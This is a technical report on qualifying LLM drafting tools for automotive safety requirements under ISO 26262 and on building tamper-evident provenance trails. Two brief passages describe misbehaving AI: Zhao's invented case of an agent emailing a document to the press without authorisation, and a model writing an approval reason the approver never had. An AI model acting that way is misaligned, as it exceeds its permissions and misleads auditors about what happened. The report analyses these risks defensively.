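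Workload also affects how many errors remain. If the tool writes 2,000 requirements containing 100 errors, and the first reviewer has no extra time, the catch rate might fall from 80% to 60%. That would leave 40 errors, four times as many as with half the output.

None of these figures include omissions. If the tool also failed to write 20 necessary requirements, they would not be among the 1,000 that the reviewers read.

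The 5% and 80% figures are invented, and a company should measure its own. It could plant 20 known errors in a draft and count how many the reviewers find. Some of the errors should be deletions, such as removing the limit on false alarms, because a test with only wrong clause numbers would overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

### What practitioners say they want

In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 AI and requirements practitioners about using AI agents to check requirements against the AI Act, and also interviewed ten experts. The percentages are only a rough guide because there were so few participants, mostly from the researchers' own networks.

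Twelve of the 15 would let AI draft and structure requirements, ten would let it write test cases, and nine would let it handle documentation and traceability. Eight wanted a tool that works alongside people and needs human approval for every decision. Most would accept an error rate of at most 10%. That limit is generous, because 1,000 requirements could then contain 100 errors, and a reviewer who caught 80% of them would miss 20.

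Time may be a bigger obstacle than willingness. Nearly half of the respondents spent less than ten hours a month matching their projects to legal obligations and checking the result. At five minutes per requirement, ten hours is enough to review 120, so reviewing 1,000 would take more than eight months.

The paper also shows that an impossible detail can get past its readers. It gives the survey's opening date as 29 February 2026, but 2026 was not a leap year.

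### Practices that can help

The most promising practice, and one of the simplest, is for engineers to write their own hazard list before they see the AI's. Siddique recommends then giving the finished list to the AI and asking what is missing. This keeps the AI from narrowing the engineers' thinking while they write the list, although they may still defer to it when they revise.

Alternatively, the engineers and the AI can work separately while a lead analyst combines the results. This takes longer, but the misses are more likely to be independent, and in the calculation above, independent misses leave 2 errors instead of 10. ISO 26262 has a process for judging software tools, but Siddique argues that it doesn't cover how a tool's output affects the people reading it, so the company should assess the whole way of working.

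The form of the request matters too. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that just asking a model to list hazards often gives inconsistently structured results that are hard to trace. Tetteh and colleagues use software that creates an empty slot for every combination of a controller, one of its actions and one of four ways the action could be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot with a hazard or explain why there isn't one. For the signal controller, one slot might cover what happens if it ends the red light for cars too early.

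The slots reveal omissions only for the controllers and actions on a list that the model also writes. If that list leaves out the button that pedestrians press, there will be no slot for what happens when the button sticks. An engineer should therefore write the list, or at least check it first.

The same software checks for vague wording and unverified standards. If it finds an error, it blocks PDF export of the report until someone fixes the problem or writes a justification. Checks like these are good at finding invented sources and untestable requirements, but they can't detect a wrong distance in a well-worded requirement.

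A company can also have ordinary software, rather than the model, look up the ASIL from the three ratings, which it can do without error. An engineer still needs to judge the ratings, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the engineer should spend the most time on controllability and on situational details the draft may have left out.

### The case for AI drafting

People also write bad requirements. An engineer working alone can leave out "and night" as easily as a drafting tool can. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, a good hazard list often takes expert workshops and several rounds of review, which a small company may not be able to afford. Qi and colleagues thought even the 2023 version of ChatGPT might outperform human experts if engineers designed the process carefully.

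AI is particularly useful for adding to a list. If a model suggests 50 conditions that could blind the detector and 49 are useless or already listed, an engineer loses perhaps an hour and finds one hazard that everybody had missed. But if the engineer treats the 50 suggestions as the complete list, any hazard the model left out could be overlooked.

The human baseline is also less certain than the studies suggest. In SAFARI, two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, but they were checking existing ratings. Two teams rating cases from scratch might agree much less often, so some of the models' low scores may reflect differences of judgement. Such differences explain less convincingly why a model would fail to assign an ASIL to a hazard that engineers graded C.

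Whether AI drafting leaves fewer errors than writing by hand depends on how many errors reviewers catch, as well as how many are in the draft. Suppose engineers writing by hand get 8% of 1,000 requirements wrong, and an AI tool gets 5% wrong. If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in each set, 16 remain in the handwritten set and 10 in the AI's. But if the AI's fluent style makes its errors harder to spot and the reviewer catches only 60% of them, 20 remain, which is four more than in the handwritten set.

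## Deciding how far to trust the drafting tool under ISO 26262

Clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8 gives a procedure for deciding how much confidence a company needs in a software tool before relying on it for safety-related work. The company assesses the tool together with the checks around it, which suits a drafting tool because a reviewer may or may not catch its errors.

The company that uses the tool is fully responsible for qualifying it, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021). A supplier can help with manuals, error lists and test reports, but a qualification is valid only for a specific application.

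### From tool impact to confidence level

The company first records what it will assess. In *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, Bagnara lists the tool's identity, configuration, use and operating environment, and the highest ASIL of the work. For the drafting tool, the configuration should include the model version, the prompt template, the temperature and the documents the tool searches, because all of them affect the draft.

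Two ratings follow. Tool impact is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is the company's confidence that it would prevent a malfunction or catch the result. High confidence is TD1, medium is TD2 and anything less is TD3. Together they give the tool confidence level, or TCL:

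| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

According to itemis' *Tool qualification*, a tool needs no qualification at TCL1, needs it at TCL2, and needs the most rigorous kind at TCL3.

As Bagnara describes the level, TCL1 means the company requires little confidence in the tool because other checks should catch its errors. The name is easy to misread as a sign that the tool is reliable, but Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* warns that at TCL1 the company shouldn't rely on the tool being correct and must manually verify everything it produces.

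Vendors sometimes advertise that a tool has "achieved" a certain tool confidence level (TCL). Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* calls this misleading because the level depends on how a company uses the tool in its own process. A vendor's TCL1 rating means little to a customer whose engineers don't do the checks the vendor assumed.

### Three uses of the same tool

The same drafting tool can end up at any of the three levels.

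| Use | Tool impact | Error detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in an approved requirement, with every change marked for an engineer | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Draft R-17 for expert review | TI2 | Depends on the review | TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 |
| Declare that a test covers R-17, with no further check | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

A language model asked only to correct spelling may return a whole new sentence, so even this task could affect safety. While fixing "nigth" in R-17, it could also shorten "at least 99%" to "99%". TI2 is therefore the safer rating. TD1 is justified because ordinary software can mark every changed character, and an engineer can reliably check a handful of marks. If the tool saved its changes unmarked and nobody compared the versions, the same job would be TCL3.

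Drafting R-17 is TI2 because the tool's first draft left out "and night". The tool confidence level (TCL) then depends entirely on the review. An expert who compares the draft with an independent list of conditions might justify TD1. TD2 seems more realistic for a hurried expert who only reads the draft, and TD3 applies if people approve drafts without reading them. The company could therefore move from TCL3 to TCL1 by improving the review, without changing the language model.

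In the last use, the tool writes no requirement but can fail to detect an error. Suppose it links R-17 to the daytime test, V-31, and reports the requirement as covered. If nobody checks the link, nobody notices that the night test is missing. An engineer could lower the level by opening every test, but would then redo much of the work the tool was supposed to save.

### The evidence for the review

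The definitions give no percentage for "high confidence", and Siemens calls the error detection rating subjective. A company that claims TD1 avoids all further qualification work, so it has a strong incentive to rate its reviewers' ability to catch errors highly.

Planting known errors in drafts gives some evidence of how reliably reviewers catch errors, but a small test doesn't prove much. If reviewers find all 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could still be as low as 86%, because reviewers with that rate would find all 20 about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To support a claim of 99% with the same confidence, they would have to find about 300 planted errors without missing any. Even then, the planted errors might be easier to find than real ones.

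Later tests can also count towards error detection, but only if they would reveal the error. If R-17 includes only the words "by day", engineers who work from it will write a daytime test, and the detector may well pass. A test drive planned by people who have never seen R-17 is more likely to include night driving. The company should therefore give little weight to checks that depend on the draft.

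Siddique argues that an AI draft may make reviewers worse at catching its errors, so the company also has to measure the review with AI drafts, not handwritten ones.

### The four qualification methods

At TCL2 and TCL3, the company chooses among four methods. The toolmaker TASKING gives these recommendations:

| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C, TCL2 | ASIL C, TCL3 | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
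| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

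Siemens reports that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends developing a tool to a safety standard at TCL2, which conflicts with TASKING's entry for ASIL D. A company using a TCL2 tool at ASIL D should check Tables 4 and 5 in Part 8 of the standard.

R-17 is ASIL B, so the first two methods would be preferred. But the choice depends on the highest ASIL that applies, as Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains. If the company also lets the tool mark R-22, the ASIL D requirement on frozen images, as covered by tests, the company has to follow the ASIL D column.

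Only validation looks practical for a hosted language model. A record of successful use takes time to build, and the vendor may replace the model first. Evaluating the development process requires access that customers rarely get. Feakins and colleagues say that companies deploying general-purpose models have minimal access to the models' technical specifications. They also doubt that such models are developed under the engineering processes the car industry expects, which makes the fourth method, development to a safety standard, unlikely too.

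Validation means testing the tool for its intended use. Siemens prefers validation for its own products because a written process doesn't prove that anyone followed it. The argument is reasonable, although Siemens also has a commercial interest in making it.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) uses a set of test cases to validate that a conventional tool detects violations, and considers a subset of all possible cases sufficient. This is easier to accept for a conventional program because similar inputs usually run through the same code. With a language model, a slightly different prompt can produce a very different requirement, so passing one test is weaker evidence that the model will handle the next case correctly.

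### Why a hosted language model is hard to qualify

Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, argues that probabilistic output doesn't fit qualification processes built around predictability. If the drafting tool left out "and night" in 5% of runs, it would still pass ten runs in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Validating the tool therefore requires running each prompt many times and reporting an error rate, and somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable.

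The vendor can also replace the model after validation. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that each new version of a tool needs requalification, which is slow and expensive. Siemens rejects certificates that claim to cover all future versions, and says the company using the tool must at least reassess it after changes. If a vendor updates a hosted model without notice, the company may not know that it needs to reassess the tool.

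An engineer who has permission to draft requirements in a chat window can also use it to choose an ASIL or approve a test. Each use has its own classification, and the company may have assessed only the drafting.

A malfunction of the drafting tool is also hard to define. A compiler malfunctions if the program it produces doesn't do what the source code specifies. But if the drafting tool's search returned only daytime trials, a draft that says "by day" accurately reflects its input. The company can call this a malfunction, or validate the tool, only if it has specified what a correct draft must contain, such as the lighting conditions.

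The company could start by collecting typical faults. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* did this for program code, using six models and four safety-related tasks, and catalogued the most frequent faults to help human reviewers. A similar catalogue for requirements would give the company a first definition of a malfunction.

### Fixed versions, regression sets, narrow tasks and automatic checks

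A company can fix the model version by running a downloaded model on its own computers, where no vendor can change it. The prompt template, search software and project documents also need version numbers, because changing any of them can change the draft. Freezing the model does not correct its weaknesses, and its output can still vary between runs.

Running a model locally may also mean accepting a weaker one. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) wanted a local model to protect confidential data and chose a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder. It scored 60.3% on a test of programming in 40 languages, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but a company should still test the local model it can run instead of relying on results for a larger hosted one.

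A **regression set** is a fixed collection of inputs with known good requirements, which the company reruns after every change to the tool. R-17 would be a good case, which the tool would pass only if its draft includes night. Rerunning the set can catch an old mistake that a new version has brought back, but not a kind of mistake that nobody has thought to include.

Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) warn in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* that traditional text metrics misjudge differences that matter for safety. If a draft of R-17 omits "and night", it still has 22 of the 24 words, so a simple measure of shared words would score the defective draft at 92%. To score the drafts, the company needs to test for the specific conditions and numbers or have an expert judge them.

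The people who tune the prompts shouldn't see the whole set either, since they could tune the tool to work well only on those examples. Kirchner and Knoll take a similar precaution with generated code. When it fails a unit test, they withhold the details of the failure from the model so that it doesn't just learn to pass that test.

The company could limit the tool to putting an engineer's notes into a standard sentence form and block other requests. This makes a malfunction easier to define, because every number and condition in the notes should reappear in the draft. The restriction doesn't help if the engineer forgot to mention a condition, such as night, and it gives up much of what makes a language model useful, such as suggesting hazards that nobody has considered.

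**Deterministic checks after generation.** Ordinary software can check a draft the same way every time. Kirchner and Knoll check the structure of generated driving code, compile it, look for coding-rule violations, run unit tests and then try the code in a simulator. A requirement written in English can't be compiled, but software can confirm that it contains "shall", that its units are valid and that the 40 m matches the approved source. It can't confirm that the source is right. Such checks support a better error detection rating only for the errors they can find.

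### Published classifications

There are very few published examples. The clearest comes from NVIDIA, where Di Miscio and Saracino describe an AI tool that reviews software requirements for the company's DriveOS vehicle software. The tool breaks requirements into small units and checks their decomposition, correctness, completeness and consistency, but can't edit them. Di Miscio and Saracino rate it TI2 and TD1, and expect the formal assessment to confirm TCL1.

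The tool operates in eight phases, each of which is checked for possible errors. Five phases are deterministic, two are mixed and one consists mainly of language-model analysis. The most serious error is a false negative, in which the tool misses a defect and the engineer assumes there is none. The tool is therefore tuned to miss fewer defects, which means it raises more false alarms.

The weak point is TD1, which Di Miscio and Saracino base on safeguards in the tool, workflow controls and later checks. They also argue that people can't review everything, because thousands of documents produce tens of millions of pairs, and comparing them would take tens of thousands of engineering days. If engineers look only at what the tool flags, nobody reviews its false negatives at that stage. If they review everything, TD1 is more convincing, but the tool saves less time. Di Miscio and Saracino acknowledge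 part of this problem by ruling out the tool's findings as the sole evidence that requirements are adequate.

Their classification also doesn't apply to a tool that writes R-17. They recommend introducing AI reviewers before AI generators, because a generator can put errors directly into the documents.

Other sources predict stricter classifications. In 2019, *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* suggested that tools for building machine-learning systems could be classified as TCL2 or TCL3, because their errors are hard to detect by other means. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* predicts that code generation will need the strictest qualification category. The safety consultancy LHP applies clause 11 to the whole AI workflow, and for some combinations of task and ASIL it rules out AI until the workflow is qualified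 at TCL3.

### Positions in the industry and in draft standards

No certification body appears to have published a position on language models that draft requirements. The closest thing to a shared view comes from a June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Its working assumption was that engineers can use AI if a person stays in the loop, but shouldn't claim credit for its output until qualification standards address AI. In practice, that means not relying on the tool's draft of R-17 until someone has checked it.

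The next edition of ISO 26262 may not settle how far to trust the drafting tool. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) included AI among the topics the edition needed to cover. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 on 14 October, and the draft's scope still doesn't mention AI.

A separate draft, ISO/IEC TS 22440, looks more promising. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its first part will contain requirements for using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, alongside the existing safety standards. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

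## Recording the path from a requirement to an accepted decision

A company that relies on reviewers to catch the drafting tool's errors must be able to show what the tool wrote and what the reviewers did about it. The provenance trail records both. For R-17, it should lead from the first draft to the sentence engineers now work from, including the draft that left out "and night".

### Entities, activities and agents

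The W3C's PROV model describes a history using three main terms. An entity is a thing, such as one version of R-17, the prompt behind it or a report on a camera trial. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as a drafting run, an edit or an approval. An agent is "something that bears responsibility for an activity or the existence of an entity", as the metadata organisation Dublin Core summarises it. Here the agents are the engineer, the approver and the drafting tool. The tool is listed as an agent only for record-keeping, and the company is still legally responsible for R-17.

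Named relations connect these items. Most of them point back in time, so a reader can start from the accepted text and work back to its sources. prov, a Python library that implements the model, supports relations such as these:

| Relation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| wasGeneratedBy | Version 1 of R-17 | The drafting run that produced it |
| used | The drafting run | The prompt and a summary of camera trials |
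| wasAssociatedWith | The drafting run | The tool, and the engineer who started it |
| wasRevisionOf | Version 2 | Version 1 |
| wasInvalidatedBy | Version 2 | The approval of the version that replaced it |

PROV dates from 2013, before engineers drafted requirements with language models. *LLMography* (2026) points out that general provenance models don't specify how to represent prompts, corrections, rejected alternatives or a person's validation of the result. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap by adding types for AI agents, model calls, prompts and responses. Each call uses a prompt and a model with recorded settings, and generates a response.

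PROV also has no direct way to express that a report supports or contradicts a draft, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), although it can record that the draft came from the report. A summary of daytime trials might be the source of the 99% in R-17 yet provide no evidence that the figure holds at night. The company can add its own "supports" link, but this gap is harder to fill because a person has to read both texts and decide whether the link is justified.

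### The states of a requirement

PROV has no states for work in progress, so the company has to add them. Five are enough for most requirements:

| State | Meaning | Who can set it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The text exists, but nobody has put it forward | The drafting tool or an engineer |
| Proposed | An engineer has checked the text and asks for approval | An engineer |
| Accepted | A named person with the authority to do so has approved this exact version | The approver |
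| Rejected | Somebody has decided not to use the text | An engineer or the approver |
| Superseded | The company once accepted this version and has since accepted another in its place | The approver |

The tool can only create drafts. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) also recommends treating any AI-generated requirement as a draft until it is systematically reviewed and approved by someone who knows the field. The workflow in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) similarly requires an explicit human decision before the output of several models becomes the final text, and it records that decision.

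Each version of R-17 has its own state. While version 3 is waiting for approval, version 2 is still accepted, and engineers should keep working from it.

### What to record at each step

| Field | Example from R-17 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | The model's exact version and a temperature of 0.7 | A fault in one version may affect every draft it produced |
| Prompt | The engineer's request and the version of the template around it | The request itself may have left something out |
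| Retrieved sources | The summary of daytime camera trials, with its version | Shows what information the model had |
| Raw output | The draft that ends "by day" | Rerunning the prompt may not reproduce it |
| Human edit | "and night" added | Separates the tool's work from the engineer's |
| Reviewer and authority | The safety manager, who may approve requirements up to ASIL B | A name alone doesn't show that the person was allowed to decide |
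| Reason | Pedestrians also step out after dark | Lets a later reader challenge the decision |
| Time | The date, hour and minute of each step | Shows whether approval came before or after the test |
| Links | T-9, which leads up to hazard H-2, and tests V-31 and V-32 | Shows what else to check when the text changes |

*IDEA2* (2026) keeps a similar record for competency questions, which a structured knowledge base must answer and which serve as its requirements. Each record shows whether a language model or a person wrote the question, links it to its source document, and stores the outcome of every review. It also stores the model version, temperature and random seed, which *IDEA2* says allows exact replication. A hosted model may still produce different output with the same settings, so the company should keep the raw output as well.

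Software can fill in most of these fields automatically, but a person has to supply the reason. Souza and colleagues' system, for example, wraps each call to a model and saves the prompt, response, provider, model name and settings.

### R-17's trail

Suppose Jansen is the engineer who drafts R-17 and Brandt is the safety manager who approves it. The trail contains five records:

| No. | Time | Who | Action | State afterwards | Reason |
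|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March 2026, 10:02 | Drafting tool, started by Jansen | Generates version 1, ending "by day" | Version 1 drafted | None |
| 2 | 9 March, 10:40 | Jansen | Rejects version 1 and writes version 2, which adds "and night" | Version 1 rejected, version 2 proposed | "H-2 can happen after dark. The search found only daytime trials." |
| 3 | 12 March, 15:20 | Brandt | Approves version 2 | Version 2 accepted | "Covers day and night. The 40 m matches T-9." |
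| 4 | 14 September, 09:15 | Jansen | Writes version 3 with 50 m, at the car maker's request, and marks the links to T-9, V-31 and V-32 for review | Version 3 proposed | "A car at 90 km/h needs more than 46 m to stop." |
| 5 | 2 November, 11:30 | Brandt | Approves version 3 | Version 3 accepted, version 2 superseded | "T-9 now also requires 50 m. Both tests must be run again." |

Record 4 reopens the links because the tests covered a different requirement. The detector may have passed V-32 in June, but that test only went up to 40 m. If the database links "R-17" to "V-32" without version numbers, the pass carries over to version 3, and the documents wrongly show that the detector was tested up to 50 m. Each link should therefore include the version numbers of both the requirement and the test.

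### What an auditor can reconstruct

The third record shows that Brandt checked the 40 m against T-9, which contained the same mistake, and not against the speed of the car. An auditor can see from this how a range that was too short got through approval. The auditor can also look at the other requirements Brandt approved, because comparing a number only with the requirement above it will miss any error the two share.

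Record 2 is useful beyond R-17. If the search returned the same summary of daytime trials for 30 other requirements, those requirements may also omit night conditions. With the retrieved sources on file, an engineer can list all 30 in seconds. Souza and colleagues designed their model partly to trace where wrong data originated and which later results it affected.

The times show when each version was in force. Any detector built between 12 March and 2 November followed the 40 m requirement, and the car maker may need to know which cars have one.

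If the company keeps only the final text, the auditor sees a well-written requirement for 5 to 50 m by day and night. Nothing suggests that the tool left out a condition, that the range was once too short, or that other requirements might have the same faults. The company also loses the data it needs to measure the tool's performance. If it keeps the rejected drafts, it can count how many of the last 500 drafts needed a correction that affected safety, which is much better evidence for a tool assessment than the engineers' general impression.

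### Hash chains

A database administrator could alter record 3 next year so that Brandt appears to have checked the stopping distance. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data, and with a good method it is practically impossible to find different data with the same fingerprint. In a chain, the software calculates each record's hash from the record's contents and the previous record's hash.

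As a toy example, suppose three records have the contents 14, 52 and 30, and each hash is the last two digits of three times the previous hash plus the contents. Starting from 0, the hashes are 14, 94 and 12. If somebody changes the first record from 14 to 15, the recalculated hashes are 15, 97 and 21, which don't match the stored ones. Real systems use methods such as SHA-256, whose hashes are far longer and can't be reversed or matched by trial and error.

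*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tests a small open-source library that works this way. The library detected all 2,000 random alterations in the test (500 each of edits, deletions, insertions and changes of order). The mathematics guarantees this result if the code is correct, so the test mainly checks the code.

A hash chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole database from changing a record and recalculating every hash after it, as Nakrani acknowledges. At the library's speed of about 22 microseconds per record, rewriting the trail for 1,000 requirements with six records each would take about 0.13 seconds.

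Deleting the newest records is even easier, because no later hash depends on them. To detect that they are missing, an auditor needs a later hash from another source, although Ojewale and colleagues describe replaying the chain as a way to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the trail.

### Outside timestamps and signatures

The company can fix both problems by giving the latest hash to someone outside it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that when one party controls both a log and its checks, readers may still have to trust that party even if the log is tamper-evident. The company could email the latest hash to the car maker every Friday, or send it to a timestamping service that returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. Neither the car maker nor the service has to see the records.

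An outside timestamp also prevents backdating. If the company invents a reason in 2029 for the 40 m, it can't get a 2026 timestamp for it. The protection starts only when the hash leaves the company, so if the company emails the hash on Friday, somebody could still rewrite Monday's records on Thursday.

A digital signature adds evidence of who made a record. Brandt signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An administrator who recalculates the chain can't forge Brandt's signature without the secret key. If the company stores everyone's secret keys on a server that the administrator controls, the signatures add very little evidence.

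The signature also has to cover the specific decision it is meant to approve. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an AI agent emails a document to the press. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows that somebody clicked a button, but the email was still unauthorised under the firm's policy.

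The record "Brandt approved R-17" could apply to any version of R-17, including one edited after the approval. Brandt's signature should cover the hash of version 2's exact text, so that changing even one word makes the signature invalid for the new text.

### Intact records can still be false

Jansen could copy a sentence from a private chat with a language model and paste it into the database as original work. The trail would then contain a correctly hashed, signed and timestamped record that Jansen wrote the sentence. The guarantee in Nakrani's library covers only changes made after recording, so it depends on people recording honestly from the start.

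Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, make a similar distinction for a computer that an attacker has taken over. Their system can protect the records made before the attack, but it can't guarantee that any new record is true. They also explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, since their recorder can't protect an event that never reaches it.

To find missing records, somebody has to compare the trail with a record that neither the drafting tool nor its users write. For example, if every request to a language model has to pass through one company server, that server's count of requests should match the number in the trail. This check would still miss a chat with a model on Jansen's own phone.

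No technical measure can show how carefully Brandt read version 2 before signing. Zhao lists what an approver understood among the things that cannot be known even when every record is present. A three-second gap between opening the text and approving it would suggest careless reading, but a ten-minute gap could mean careful reading or a break.

### What the published designs cost

Ojewale and colleagues propose software that collects events from many tools, a store that nobody can edit unnoticed, and functions for auditors to search and verify it. People can enter approvals, waivers and attestations (formal statements such as "the tests are complete"). An organisation can add its own rules, for instance that a model can't go into use without an earlier approval. The company could use a similar rule to stop R-17 going from drafted to accepted in one step.

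Nakrani's library focuses on the reader, who can give it a conclusion and get back all the evidence behind it in order, along with the result of the hash check. Bindschaedler and colleagues go furthest in providing outside proof, by publishing hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

| Design | Published evaluation |
|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | A working prototype; they call the effort modest but give no measurements |
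| Souza and colleagues | A demonstration on a planned 3D-printing process |
| Nakrani | About 22 microseconds per record; checking 100,000 records took 1.2 seconds |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record; publishing hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 records |

For 6,000 records, the figures from Bindschaedler and colleagues come to about 0.3 seconds, 3 MB and 14 cents, which is too little to justify leaving out tamper evidence. The engineers' time costs much more, and none of these evaluations measures it. If Jansen needs two minutes to write each reason, 1,000 requirements take about 33 hours.

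The company probably doesn't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think it is worth using when two parties might have a dispute and haven't agreed on a neutral third party. They think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that have agreed on an auditor.

There is little evidence on whether these trails help the people who read them. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared structured searches with plain text searches on simulated incidents. Every record that the structured searches returned was relevant. When they searched for the safety rules used to check an action, only about 1 in 77 results from the text search was relevant. This is a good reason to use separate fields instead of one long log file, but the test involved no auditors. Ojewale and colleagues list studies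 with developers, auditors and regulators as future work.

Practice lags behind the designs. Lai and colleagues surveyed 15 practitioners, none of whom had automated evidence collection. The most common methods included checklists, tables and wikis. Seven practitioners wanted immutable audit logs as a condition for using AI agents to check requirements.

### Do the rules ask who drafted a text?

The AI Act doesn't require the technical file to state whether a person or a language model wrote it. Article 11, in the European Commission's July 2026 text, covers what the file must achieve and when it must exist, but not who writes it. The Commission's text of Annex IV has no field for the author of a requirement. Apart from the declaration of conformity, it requires names or signatures only on test reports.

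Two points come close to requiring this. Point 2(a) covers third-party tools used in development, where relevant, so the file may need a general description such as "we drafted the requirements with this model and an engineer reviewed each one", which is far less than a record for every sentence. Point 6 covers relevant changes to the system, but the correction from "by day" to "by day and night" was made before the system existed.

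The European Commission's *Article 17* also requires the quality management system to cover design control and modifications to the AI system, so an auditor can ask who is allowed to approve R-17 and how the company records the approval. The provider can choose the form of the record, but the October 2025 draft of the quality management standard calls for a documented review and approval of requirements.

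Companies that follow the clauses on change management and documentation management in ISO 26262 Part 8 normally give each document an author, an approver, a version, a change history and a status. The author field doesn't show whether a person or the tool wrote the text, because Jansen could be the named author of a document that the tool drafted in full. The company should check the wording of both clauses in its own copy of the standard before telling an auditor what they require.

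Automotive SPICE, a separate model that car makers use to assess their suppliers' development processes, is more explicit about changes. According to UL, each change request needs its own identifier, the person who started it, the reason and a status, and somebody has to approve it before work begins. Record 4 would need all of these.

| Record | Is it required? |
|---|---|
| Reasons for key design choices | Yes, under Annex IV, point 2(b) |
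| Relevant changes to the detector | Yes, under Annex IV, point 6 |
| Procedures for modifications, records and responsibilities | Yes, under Article 17 |
| Documented approval of requirements | Under the draft quality management standard, if the company follows it |
| Initiator and reason for each change request | Under Automotive SPICE, if the customer asks for it |
| How the company used third-party tools in development | Where relevant, under Annex IV, point 2(a) |
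| Author of each sentence, human or AI | Not under the AI Act, but prudent |
| Prompts, retrieved sources and raw outputs | Not under the AI Act, but prudent |
| Rejected drafts | Not under the AI Act, but prudent |

The AI Act therefore does not require companies to store every prompt. However, a company may need its prompts to find other requirements with the same fault, or to show that it gave its own reasons at the time.

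### The case against keeping everything

If each drafting attempt takes up 100 KB including its sources, five attempts at each of 1,000 requirements come to only 500 MB, but readers could struggle to find the few records that matter among those 5,000 attempts. Ojewale and colleagues expect trails for large systems to grow to millions of records, which nobody can use without good tools for filtering and summarising them.

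Prompts can also contain other people's confidential information. To draft R-17, Jansen may have pasted in part of the car maker's unpublished hazard analysis. If the company keeps a copy of every prompt, the analysis could also be stolen or leaked from those copies. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record with its own key, so that the company can show an auditor three records without revealing the rest. But they warn that a court order could force the company to hand over a higher-level key that opens a whole batch.

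A prompt might contain personal data, such as the name of an injured pedestrian whose complaint it quotes. EU data protection law generally lets companies keep such data only for as long as they need it, but a hash chain appears to rule out deleting anything. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a chain that contains only a hash of the sensitive text, while the text itself is stored separately in encrypted form. The company can then erase the text, record that it did so, and still verify the chain. If the text is short, such as a surname, someone could work it out from the hash by trying likely names, so the software should mix a secret random value into the hash and erase that value along with the text.

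The trail also records employees' work. It could show that Jansen corrects 12 drafts an hour and a colleague 20, and a manager might use that to push for faster reviews. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such logs for surveillance and want access to them limited and recorded.

Lawyers may worry most about rejected drafts. Suppose the tool suggested a requirement on headlight glare, Jansen rejected it because glare seemed unlikely, and a driver later hit a pedestrian in those conditions. The rejected draft would be awkward in court. Engineers who know this may write guarded reasons or none, which would make the trail less useful for safety. But a company that kept no record of the draft would have no evidence that anyone had considered glare, and a sensible reason written at the time could help its defence. Deleting drafts after an accident would look far worse than never having kept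 them.

As a reasonable compromise, the company could set retention periods in advance. It could keep accepted versions, reasons, approvals, changes and links, as well as the last draft before each acceptance and that draft's sources, for the same ten years as the technical file. It could delete other attempts after two years unless an investigation or lawsuit is under way or likely. *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires member states to decide how authorities keep access to the official documentation if a provider goes bankrupt. Records outside that documentation, such as prompts on a supplier's server, may be lost.

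### Reasons written by a model

If the drafting tool fills in the reason field, it can record a reason the approver never had, because the text it works from contains nothing about what the approver was thinking. Asked why Brandt approved version 2, a model might write that 40 m "provides an adequate safety margin at typical urban speeds". Brandt approved it because the number matched T-9, and never considered urban speeds. The model's version sounds better, but an auditor who read it would miss that nobody had checked the stopping distance.

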